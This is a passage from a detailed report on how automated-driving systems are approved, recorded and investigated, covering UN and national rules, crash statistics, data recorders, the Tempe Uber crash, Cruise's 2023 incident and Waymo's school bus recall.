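The small safety case treats detection, prediction and planning as separate sources of failure, but an end-to-end model may not have separate parts to test. In October 2026 Japan submitted a paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, on how the UN rules should deal with such systems. The paper recognises their benefits, including flexible responses to traffic and lower costs from relying less on detailed maps, but also raises three concerns.

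One difficulty is that people can see little of how the model makes decisions. If the model never outputs a list of pedestrians, nobody can directly measure how often it detects them. Recordings are enough to test a separate detector, but testing the whole model requires a simulator or driving on a road. Models that also output objects and predictions, as Waymo's does, only partly solve this problem.

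Another concern is that engineers who rerun a situation may get a different result. A diffusion planner's random starting noise is easy to reproduce if the vehicle stores the number that generated it, along with the software version and the sensor data. Tiny differences in camera timing, or in the order in which a chip adds numbers, are harder to recreate.

The third is root-cause analysis after an accident. When a modular system misses a cyclist, engineers know to examine the perception software. In an end-to-end model, the fault may be spread over millions of weights. Engineers can retrain the model on similar scenes until it handles them correctly, without learning why it failed or whether it will fail in a slightly different scene. In-service reporting is much less useful if the manufacturer can't explain the events it reports.

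Japan proposes that the working group identify and discuss the issues, then amend the rules where necessary. The discussion would include possible requirements that apply only to end-to-end systems. These would be hard to reconcile with the group's terms of reference, which call for performance-based and technology-neutral proposals. Requiring every system to be able to reproduce its decisions from stored data would avoid the conflict, though the requirement would be hardest to meet with end-to-end models.

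The Netherlands presented a different approach, also in October. Authorities would audit how a company manages its AI, from collecting data to monitoring the finished model, and would not need to test each model or issue a new approval for each update. This would suit software that changes often, but the authority would assess the car's behaviour less directly. An authority that relied on this approach would need good in-service data to notice when a well-managed process had produced a bad model.

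ADS2, the working group for the second phase, is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague from December 7 to 11, 2026, and has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments. It has six co-chairs and decides by consensus. End-to-end systems are one of many items on its list, along with remote assistance and priority vehicles.

The European Commission has proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. It also wants safety indicators that give warning before a crash. Its researchers tested some on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, they could use the distance to the vehicle ahead to pick out the crash about 88% of the time. That is accurate enough to help compare fleets, but much less useful for judging one action, because normal driving is so much more common than crashing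 that most short gaps between vehicles aren't followed by a crash.

### Approval in the EU, China and the US

| Rules | Who decides before the vehicle drives | What the decision rests on | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Approval authority | Safety management, safety case and tests | Expected to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval authority | Performance requirements, tests and the manufacturer's documents | In force, amended in March 2026 |
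| China's mandatory standard | Chinese authorities | GTR 26 with more detailed requirements | In preparation |
| US federal standards | Manufacturer | Specific rules for vehicles and their equipment | In force, with none for how an ADS drives |

The EU had its own rule for fully automated vehicles four years before the UN vote. According to the introduction to Regulation 2022/1426, automated driving systems are too complex for performance requirements and tests alone. Manufacturers therefore also have to provide documents, close to a safety case, showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk over its lifetime.

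China helped to draft GTR 26 and is basing a mandatory national standard on it. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard will add more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems and stronger rules on training and informing users. The added detail should make it easier for an authority to refuse a system, but it gives manufacturers more fixed targets to optimise for.

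In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates afterwards if it suspects a problem. Federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, and a rule about brakes or mirrors meets that requirement much more easily than an argument about unreasonable risk. The US voted for GTR 26, but Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not write it into its own regulations.

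Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, shows what this system examines. Tesla began commercial service with a few of the cars in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, after certifying that they met all applicable federal standards. That day, NHTSA opened an audit query, a review of the basis for a manufacturer's certification, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the agency will examine the process and data Tesla relied on, including how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards don't apply to the car.

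The summary of the query doesn't mention how the Cybercab drives. Even if Tesla proved it was right about every mirror and pedal, the audit would provide no evidence that the car yields to pedestrians. The UN forum dealt with missing controls in advance by amending about 90 existing regulations to also work for vehicles that lack them, according to UN News. NHTSA has studied how 81 of its standards apply to such vehicles.

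NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. On July 31, 2026, it opened a docket for comments, which it plans to keep open for a year. The fifteen possible chapters include safety cases, safety management, work zones and "behavioral competencies", so the guidance may cover many of the same topics as GTR 26, though manufacturers wouldn't have to follow it to sell their cars.

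Britain plans to require two decisions, as set out in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). Type approval would check the vehicle against technical standards, including the UN regulation. A separate authorisation would then depend on whether it can drive itself safely and legally on British roads. The second decision makes sense because a system that a foreign authority approved for wide suburban streets may never have driven on a single-track lane.

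### What crash statistics can establish

A company that already runs driverless cars can add their crash record to its safety case. How much the record proves depends on how rare the crashes are. If a certain kind of crash happens independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n miles without such a crash, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

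To show that a rate is below one per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive 300 million miles without an event. If any events occur, it has to drive farther.

| Events so far | Miles needed to show a rate below one per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 5 | 1,051 million |

At 150 miles a day per vehicle, a fleet of 3,871, the number in Waymo's recall over construction zones, would need about 17 months to drive 300 million miles. Waymo will have changed the software many times by then. Miles driven by older versions still count as evidence only if the manufacturer can argue that the new version drives at least as well.

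Waymo has published the most extensive record of driverless miles. In November 2026 Fortune reported the company's finding that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June. An earlier analysis, cited by the Department for Transport, covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025 and found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes.

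Chance can't explain a difference this large. Suppose human drivers would have had four injury crashes per million miles, or 1,080 in all. An 82% reduction leaves about 194, and random variation would typically change that number by about 14. The reduction would then almost certainly be between 79% and 85%, if the comparison is fair.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on which human drivers are included. In the published method behind its earlier figures, Waymo used police-reported crashes and mileage for human drivers in the cities where it operates, and adjusted them to match the areas where its cars drive most. It also raised the human crash rate, because people don't report nearly a third of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report its own. Without that increase, the reduction would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The adjusted human crash rate would have to be overstated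 more than fivefold for the advantage to disappear.

Insurance claims provide a partial check, since they don't depend on police reports. The Department for Transport cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. But Waymo supplied the data on its own cars. The department also notes that results from one American operator may not apply to other companies or to British roads.

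Critics have a stronger case on deaths. Koopman has long argued that robotaxi fleets haven't driven far enough to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect human drivers to have about three deaths in 270 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have two or fewer deaths over that distance about 37% of the time. Even zero deaths would only just rule out an equal death rate at the usual 95% level, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding car ran into stopped traffic. The large drop in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but that is an inference from one kind of crash to another.

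### Averages and single actions

Even a perfect comparison of crash rates would not show whether a given action was justified. Suppose Waymo's cars pass a queue of parents outside a school in one mile of every 10,000, or 27,000 of their 270 million miles. Human drivers, at four injury crashes per million miles, would have about 0.1 injury crashes over that distance. If Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous as people in that situation, they would have about one, which would not stand out in a total of 194.

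For the same reason, one bad action doesn't disprove the average. One more injury crash would lower the reduction only from 82.0% to 81.9%, however reckless the driving. A shocking video therefore doesn't show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. But a company is also mistaken if it answers the video with its crash rate, because the rate doesn't show whether the car's action was justified.

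A bad action can refute a more specific claim in the safety case. For example, seven Waymo taxis drove between the cones in May, which would have refuted a claim that the cars stay out of closed freeway lanes. The UN rule that a system's driving "shall not cause a collision" is just as absolute if we read it literally. But the same text accepts some remaining risk, so it makes more sense to treat a collision the system caused as a reason to re-examine the safety case than as automatic proof that the approval was wrong.

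How much of the safety case needs re-examining depends on whether the mistake will recur. Seven taxis with the same software made the same kind of mistake on the same day, which is a good reason to expect other taxis with that software to make it too.

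## Recording and reconstructing a decision

To judge whether a driving mistake is likely to recur, engineers need to know what caused it. If nobody was watching, their only evidence may be what the car recorded.

### The Molly problem

In the "Molly problem", an empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and there are no witnesses. The question is what investigators should be able to find out from the car. According to *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, the Autonomous Driving Alliance and the Technical University of Munich devised the problem as a counterpoint to trolley problems, which are about whom a vehicle should hit. The ITU's expert group on AI in driving used it in a public survey. The group's chair, Bryn Balcombe, told Swissinfo that the problem was meant to focus attention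 on the information needed "to justify what happened, and record what happened".

ITU's *Automotive Artificial Intelligence Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* (2023) breaks the problem into four questions:

- Did the software understand the situation?
- Did it understand the hazards?
- Did it carry out an action that reduced the risk?
- Did its driving endanger people or property?

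For the first three, the survey asked people which facts they expected the car's software to be able to recall.

| Fact about the collision | Share who expected it |
|---|---|
| Time | 99% |
| Location | 99% |
| Speed at impact | 98% |
| Whether the car detected Molly | 96% |
| When it detected her | 96% |
| Whether it detected her as a human | 91% |
| When it detected her as a human | 90% |
| When it identified the risk of a collision | 93% |
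| Whether it acted to reduce the risk | 97% |
| When it acted | 98% |
| What it did | 96% |

Anyone could take the survey online, so the respondents were probably more interested in the subject than most people. A representative sample would probably still show large majorities. But the list leaves out what the software predicted Molly would do and which other plans it considered. Investigators of a real crash needed the software's predictions to work out what had gone wrong.

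### The Tempe crash, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself along a lit road in Tempe with an operator in the driver's seat. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left. The timeline below is condensed from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

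| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classified as | Predicted path | Action or plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None | |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other | Standing still | |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Standing still | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Vehicle or other, alternating | Standing still or along the left lane | At 3.6 seconds, plans to slow for a right turn ahead |
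| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Standing still | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | | | Operator takes the wheel |

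The car detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never classed her as a pedestrian. Its software predicted where an object would go from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. Whenever the software changed her class, it discarded her past positions, which showed her walking steadily towards the car's path. It gave objects classed as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. If it classed her as a vehicle or bicycle for two readings in a row, it predicted that she would travel along her lane.

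At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber had defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. The system then suppressed braking for one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over, but it did not alert her during that second. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

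The limit on how quickly braking could build up may have mattered more than the one-second delay, which is the best-known flaw in Uber's design. The speeds in the timeline imply that the car had about 22 metres left when the emergency began. The estimates below assume that it was allowed to brake at that moment.

| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Actual response | 39 mph |
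| Braking starts at once but builds up at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Full 7 m/s² at once | 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once, about what the road allowed | Stops after 21 metres |

The last two rows are optimistic because no brakes reach full force instantly. Removing only the delay would still have reduced the impact speed by about 4 mph. Uber later removed the delay and let braking build up four times as fast.

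The errors in classification and prediction caused a much longer delay. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's past positions when its class changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In the simulation, this software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to prevent the crash. Uber was testing its own fix, but the result is consistent with the timeline.

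The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The software record shows how the car came to keep driving, but it doesn't establish how to divide responsibility between the operator and Uber.

### What an end-to-end model would leave blank

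Uber's system was modular, so investigators could read each object's class and predicted path, which appear in the middle columns of the timeline. By design, the system used each object's class to predict its path, so they could also trace a wrong prediction back to a change of class.

An end-to-end model that outputs only a path would leave both of those columns blank. Investigators would still have the speeds, the planned paths and the operator's movements, as well as the one-second suppression if engineers had written it as a separate rule outside the network. They would lose the changes in classification from vehicle to other to bicycle, the predictions, and the moment when the software detected the danger.

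The car slowed from 44.6 to 40.5 mph between 2.5 and 0.2 seconds before impact. A footnote in the report attributes the start of this slowing to the right turn ahead, which the system had already planned for 3.6 seconds before impact. With an end-to-end model, investigators would not be able to tell from the speeds and paths alone whether the car was slowing for the junction or for the pedestrian, Herzberg, and could easily mistake the slowing for a late reaction to her.

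If the model also listed objects, as Waymo's does, an entry of "vehicle" would only be a clue to how it had treated her. Uber's system, by contrast, used the class in its calculation.

Even a modular system's records need explanation from someone who knows the software. The NTSB's earlier factual report, *Vehicle Automation Report*, describes how Uber supplied a data summary and then, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor data. The log could show that the predicted path was "static", but someone who knew the software had to explain that reclassifying an object erased its history. The investigators also compared Uber's records with data from Volvo's own control modules. The two agreed on how the car had moved, but Volvo's modules had no record of how Uber's software had classified Herzberg.

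### What the law requires a car to store

Many ordinary cars have an event data recorder (EDR), which stores speed, braking and similar data around a crash. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, note that EDRs typically record only crashes severe enough to deploy the airbags. A collision with a pedestrian may not deploy them, and the one in Tempe didn't. The UN regulation on these recorders, published in EUR-Lex, also excludes location, date and time, so an EDR would not show where or when a crash happened, the two facts that almost everyone in the Molly survey expected.

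UN Regulation 185 requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The *DSSAD guidance document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the work on vehicle rules, describes two kinds of record. The first is a list of time-stamped events, such as switching the automated driving system on or off, leaving the operational design domain, or starting a fallback. The second is a time series of vehicle motion data and sensor information around a trigger such as a collision. UNECE's *Correction to the DSSAD annex in the draft UNR submission* (2026) makes images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

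Chen and Hynd, who advised the British government on the data a DSSAD should hold, also list detected collisions, emergency manoeuvres, severe faults and requests for a human to take over. The table below compares these items with the Molly questions, using Tempe as the test case.

| Molly question | Answer in Tempe | What a DSSAD could supply |
|---|---|---|
| When and where was the collision? | 9:58 p.m., Mill Avenue | A time stamp, and images that may identify the place |
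| How fast was the car going? | 39 mph | Speed, from the motion data |
| Did the car detect her, and when? | Yes, 5.6 seconds before impact | Perhaps, depending on which sensor information it keeps |
| Did it detect her as a human? | Never | Only if the sensor information includes classifications |
| When did it identify the risk? | 1.2 seconds before impact | A time stamp, if it started an emergency manoeuvre |
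| Did it act, when and how? | Planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact | Braking, steering and the start of any fallback |

A DSSAD should therefore show reliably what the car did and whether the ADS was in control, but it is less certain to show what the software had recognised. The ITU group proposed a common format that would have helped. Every system would report each object's position, speed and class, and the software's confidence in it, though this assumes that the system has such a list.

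The published summary of the guidance doesn't mention predicted paths, rejected plans or the model version. The older Regulation 157, on lane-keeping systems, does require that investigators be able to identify the software version for each recorded event. Version numbers and rejected plans both take little storage. If a planner considers 100 paths ten times a second, and each path consists of 64 pairs of four-byte numbers, as in Alpamayo-R1, 14 seconds of plans take up about 7 megabytes.

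Images alone can also misrepresent a crash. In the Tempe videos, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, whereas the radar had detected her 3.6 seconds earlier. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the dashboard camera video. Someone with only that video might have concluded that neither a person nor a machine could have avoided her.

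A more basic problem is that the recording may never be triggered. A two-tonne car that hits a 30 kg child at 25 mph slows by less than 0.4 mph from the impact itself, which a sensor designed for crashes between cars could miss. If the driving software hasn't detected the child either, nothing triggers the recorder to save the preceding seconds, and the failure that injures Molly could also cause the evidence to be lost.

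In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an additional trigger for saving data, based on time to collision. Time to collision is the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing, so a car 10 metres from a pedestrian and closing at 5 m/s has two seconds left. This trigger would also save data on near misses, but only for people the car has detected.

A seven-second recording would have covered the whole Tempe timeline, but it may be too short for a question about approach speed, such as how fast a car should pass a school queue. A car at 17 mph travels 53 metres in seven seconds. In the Santa Monica case, NHTSA asked for 30 seconds of video.

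### Replaying the decision

If a log contains no reasons, engineers can try to recreate the decision by feeding the stored sensor data to the same version of the model. If the replay produces the original plan, they can change one thing and run it again. For the Uber system, they could set Herzberg's classification to "pedestrian" and check when the car would have braked. For an end-to-end model that slowed near a pedestrian at a junction, they could erase the pedestrian from the images. If the planned speed stayed the same, the car had been slowing for the junction.

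To reproduce a plan reliably, a company has to keep

- the model's weights and the rest of the driving software, in the version that was running
- the data from every sensor the model used, with the time each reading arrived
- the model's internal memory of earlier moments, or enough earlier data to rebuild it
- the map, the route and any instructions from remote staff
- any random numbers the planner used
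- the plan that the car chose, for comparison.

A DSSAD isn't designed to store all of this. According to Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026), a summary of a June talk, its visual record will probably consist mainly of camera images, partly because of the volume of data, and the required resolution is unsettled. Images good enough for a person to recognise a child may still be too compressed for the model to reproduce its original plan.

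A self-driving car can keep the sensor data from the few seconds around a collision, even if it produces too much to keep everything. Suppose a car has six cameras, each taking ten uncompressed two-megapixel images a second. Together they produce 360 megabytes a second, or about 13 terabytes in a ten-hour day. The 14 seconds around a collision take up only 5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

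A replay can fail even if the company has kept everything, because the order in which a chip adds numbers can affect the result. In the single-precision format common in graphics chips, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has too few digits to represent the difference. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the chip does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. A chip that divides a sum among thousands of parallel calculations may add the numbers in a different order on each run.

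Such differences are usually tiny and don't affect the plan, but they matter when the system is close to a threshold, as Uber's was when it kept switching its classification between "vehicle" and "other". A reading that arrived a few milliseconds later might have made it switch at a different moment, so modular systems can be hard to replay too.

Engineers can replay the scene many times, say 1,000, with small variations. If the car brakes in every replay but didn't brake on the road, something is missing from the record. If it brakes in only 970, the model may fail in about 3% of nearly identical situations, which is more useful to know than whether one replay matched.

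Even with better storage, replay stops being accurate once the replayed car acts differently from the real one. If it brakes earlier, for example, the recorded images no longer match its position. From then on, engineers need a simulator and have to assume how other people would have moved. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk to see how its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would have handled the Tempe crash. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, so it's decent evidence that the system would have helped but weaker evidence for the exact numbers.

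### The ethical black box

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argue that robots and autonomous systems should have the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states, but make no ethical choices itself. The recordings would help investigators discover how and why a machine caused an accident, which they consider essential for holding anyone responsible.

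Continuous recording would preserve the data even if the collision didn't trigger a recording. If someone found Molly an hour after the collision, investigators could still recover the relevant minutes. Raw images from a whole day would take a lot of storage, but at the rate calculated above, ten hours of chosen and rejected plans would take only about 18 gigabytes. Recording internal states would also preserve classifications and predictions, where the system has them.

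For an end-to-end model, the relevant internal states may be millions of unlabelled numbers. Storing them would help engineers check a replay, but an investigator couldn't read them as an explanation of what the vehicle did.

The other objection is privacy, because a car that records continuously records everyone it passes, including people who have nothing to do with a crash. A company could reduce the intrusion by keeping plans and object positions for longer than images, and deleting everything after a few days unless somebody reports an incident. The company would still control the evidence. This is a bigger difference from aviation than the technology is, because a government investigator normally takes charge of the flight recorder after a plane crash.

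### Who can get the data

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver assistance system in Key Largo, Florida. As Insurance Journal (2026) recounts, he bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside. Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured. McGee was legally the driver throughout, so the case, Benavides v. Tesla, did not concern an ADS, but its dispute over data could easily arise with one.

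According to a Washington Post investigation published in August 2025, police and the victims' lawyers sought data that the car had collected around the crash, but Tesla said it couldn't find the key file. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's computer. The car had also sent a copy to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. Tesla's side conceded that the company had handled the matter clumsily but denied hiding anything.

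The car had therefore recorded the data and sent a copy off the vehicle, as a good recording system should. The victims' side still had to find a specialist who could extract the data from the damaged car's computer. A family might have had to accept that the data no longer existed if they couldn't pay for an expert or if the car's memory had burned.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Electrek considers the jury's access to internal Tesla evidence more important than the size of the verdict. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending as of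 its latest entry on July 9, when a group of business associations asked the court to overturn the verdict. Their main objections, as the Chamber summarises them, concern product liability and the size of the punitive damages, so the appeal may do little to clarify who is entitled to crash data.

Investigators obtained Uber's data more easily because a federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), requested it. US law bars the use of an NTSB accident report in a civil claim for damages, although courts can admit the investigators' separate factual reports. Those reports are a great help to victims, but the NTSB investigates only a small fraction of road crashes.

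The new UN rules would improve access to part of the record. Under guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, DSSAD data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data are stored on the vehicle or elsewhere, so an expert wouldn't have to break into a proprietary computer to read them. But the interface doesn't give an injured person a right to the data, and it doesn't cover the full sensor recordings or the model needed for a replay.

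To make those recordings harder to lose, the car could send the authority a hash of each saved file after a collision. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents. The authority couldn't reconstruct any images from it, so little privacy would be lost. But the authority would know that the file had existed, and it could detect any later change because an altered file would produce a different hash. The company could still refuse to hand the file over, but it would find it much harder to claim that no recording existed.

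## Incident reports, investigations and recalls

A recording helps only if somebody knows that a decision is worth examining. Authorities rely mostly on companies to tell them, and a company usually has to report only after its vehicle has hit something.

### What companies have to report

American companies report crashes under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It applies if an automated driving system (ADS) or a Level 2 driver assistance system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash on a public road. A car that touches nothing still counts as involved if somebody alleges that its braking or steering contributed to a collision between others. The duty to report begins when the company hears of the crash from any source, even an unverified news story. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

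California has its own rules, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rewrote in April 2026. Companies there must report crashes to the DMV in the federal format, even if the federal government stops requiring the reports. The 2026 rewrite introduced the rules' other requirements.

| Rules | What companies have to report | Deadline | Closest the report comes to a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal order, serious crashes | A death, a trip to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist struck, an airbag deployed or, for an ADS, a vehicle towed | Five days | Free-text narrative |
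| Federal order, other ADS crashes | Damage above $1,000, or less if the vehicle crashed alone or struck something | 15th of the next month | Free-text narrative |
| California, hard braking in tests | Sharp braking on roads with limits of 35 mph or more | Monthly or quarterly | Type of object that triggered the braking |
| California, system failures | Malfunctions that stop the system from driving reliably | Monthly or quarterly | A code, such as 1 for software |
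| California, immobilisations | A driverless car stuck in a traffic lane until a person moves it | Monthly or quarterly | Free-text narrative |
| California, police notices | A traffic violation that an officer says the car committed | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a danger | None |

None of these rules requires a company to state why its vehicle took an action. California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* comes closest. It has a field for the object that the system perceived, and one option is "no recognized object", so a report would show if a car braked for nothing. But if a car braked because it predicted that a cyclist would swerve, the entry would be "vulnerable road user" and would not include the prediction.

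A company can explain a vehicle's decision in the narrative section of the federal report, but it can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of that section confidential. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that a report takes two hours of staff time, with one hour for an engineer and twenty minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computing manager. That is enough time to describe a crash but rarely enough to find out why a learned model chose its path. The agency uses the reports as an early warning and asks for more information if it decides to investigate. It plans to replace the reporting order, which otherwise expires in April 2028, with a permanent regulation.

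Police officers in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" since July 1, 2026. According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or sends it to the manufacturer, which must forward it to the department. The department can then request video, speeds and steering commands. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) points out two weaknesses. The police don't have to send the department a copy, so the department may not find out if a company fails to forward a notice, and the rules set no penalty for the violation.

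UN Regulation 185 will also require prompt, short-term and periodic reports to approval authorities, from 2027 at the earliest. Whether these reports cover bad decisions that harmed nobody depends largely on the disputed definition of a "critical occurrence".

### Bad decisions that nobody has to report

If a driverless taxi runs a red light at 30 mph and misses a cyclist by half a metre, the company doesn't have to report it to NHTSA, because nothing was hit. California regulators find out only if a police officer sees it.

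Some commenters on the federal order asked NHTSA to require reports of near misses. The agency refused in May 2026 because of the extra work for companies, and noted that it also learns of problems from complaints and the media. A vague rule about near misses could produce many useless reports, since cars in cities pass close to people all day. Running a red light or passing a stopped school bus is much easier to define than a near miss.

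Some of California's new reports also omit situations where bad decisions are likely. If the Waymo vehicle in Santa Monica had stopped just short of the girl, the braking rule would not have covered it, both because the road had a 25 mph limit and because Waymo carries passengers under a deployment permit instead of a testing permit. The rule on immobilisations excludes cars that eventually move off by themselves. During a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Most of those stops would probably not count because, according to the Assembly, the cars ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot.

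The reporting requirements for driver assistance systems are even lighter. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the current order for no longer requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only serious consequence was that the car needed towing.

### Cruise's two decisions

A report can also leave out a decision the company knows about. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

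The first decision, to brake, is easier to defend, because another driver had put the woman in front of the taxi with almost no warning. Koopman has argued that a careful driver would already have slowed down for a pedestrian still in the crossing ahead. If he is right, the taxi approached the crossing too fast, but its braking once she was in its lane was not at fault.

The second decision has a clear explanation but no good justification. Cruise reported that its software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the taxi, and that it was designed to leave the traffic lane after such a collision. That is sensible when the damage is minor, but a competent driver who has just hit someone doesn't move the car before finding out where that person is. Engineers Cruise hired found that a side camera had recorded the woman's legs throughout, and that the software had briefly detected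 them but hadn't kept track of her.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the impact but left out the dragging, which staff had learned of by the next morning. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the car's first stop. Cruise disputed this, and a law firm it hired found that staff had tried to play the whole video in meetings, sometimes over a poor connection, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise later admitted that a written report was false.

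The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which licenses taxi services. It also agreed to pay $500,000 in a deferred prosecution agreement for submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. These penalties were for what Cruise told the authorities or failed to tell them. To correct the pull-over behavior, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and updated their software.

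Under the current federal order, the fields that companies must keep up to date cover the vehicle's movement before a crash but not afterwards. A second decision like Cruise's would therefore appear mainly in the narrative, if the company chose to include it. NHTSA's investigators now ask for more information, and their *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, treats a crash event as lasting until the vehicle has come safely to rest.

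### How Waymo's school bus problem came to light

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of such a bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the taxi stopped, then steered right to avoid the corner of the bus. It then turned left across the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side.

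Nobody was hit, so there was no crash report, and NHTSA learned of the incident from the media. It opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17. NHTSA knew of one event but thought there had very likely been others, because the same system was driving about two million miles a week. This was reasonable because the taxis shared their software.

The inference was right, as the Austin school district had documented 19 cases by late November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one in which a taxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six cases. Buses in Austin carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm, and without them there would have been much less public evidence of these decisions.

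The district asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA email to the company, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo would comply and whether it had fixed the software. Waymo declined to suspend its service, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent software changes sufficient.

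### The December 2025 recall

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains a driving decision unusually clearly. Waymo had designed its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. This caused no trouble with school buses until a software release, which spread through the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a taxi waiting for a school bus sometimes inferred that it was blocking the bus and "reasoned that it should proceed".

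Neither part was obviously wrong by itself. Making room for a bus is good driving, and Waymo presumably expected the new predictions to be better overall. The fault came from the combination, so testing the prediction software alone could easily have missed it. In rulebook terms, the car put making room for a bus above waiting for children. Waymo says the new software no longer does this.

The order of events is odd for a recall:

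| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 22 | First event that Waymo later linked to the fault |
| October | Engineers identify the behaviour and write a fix |
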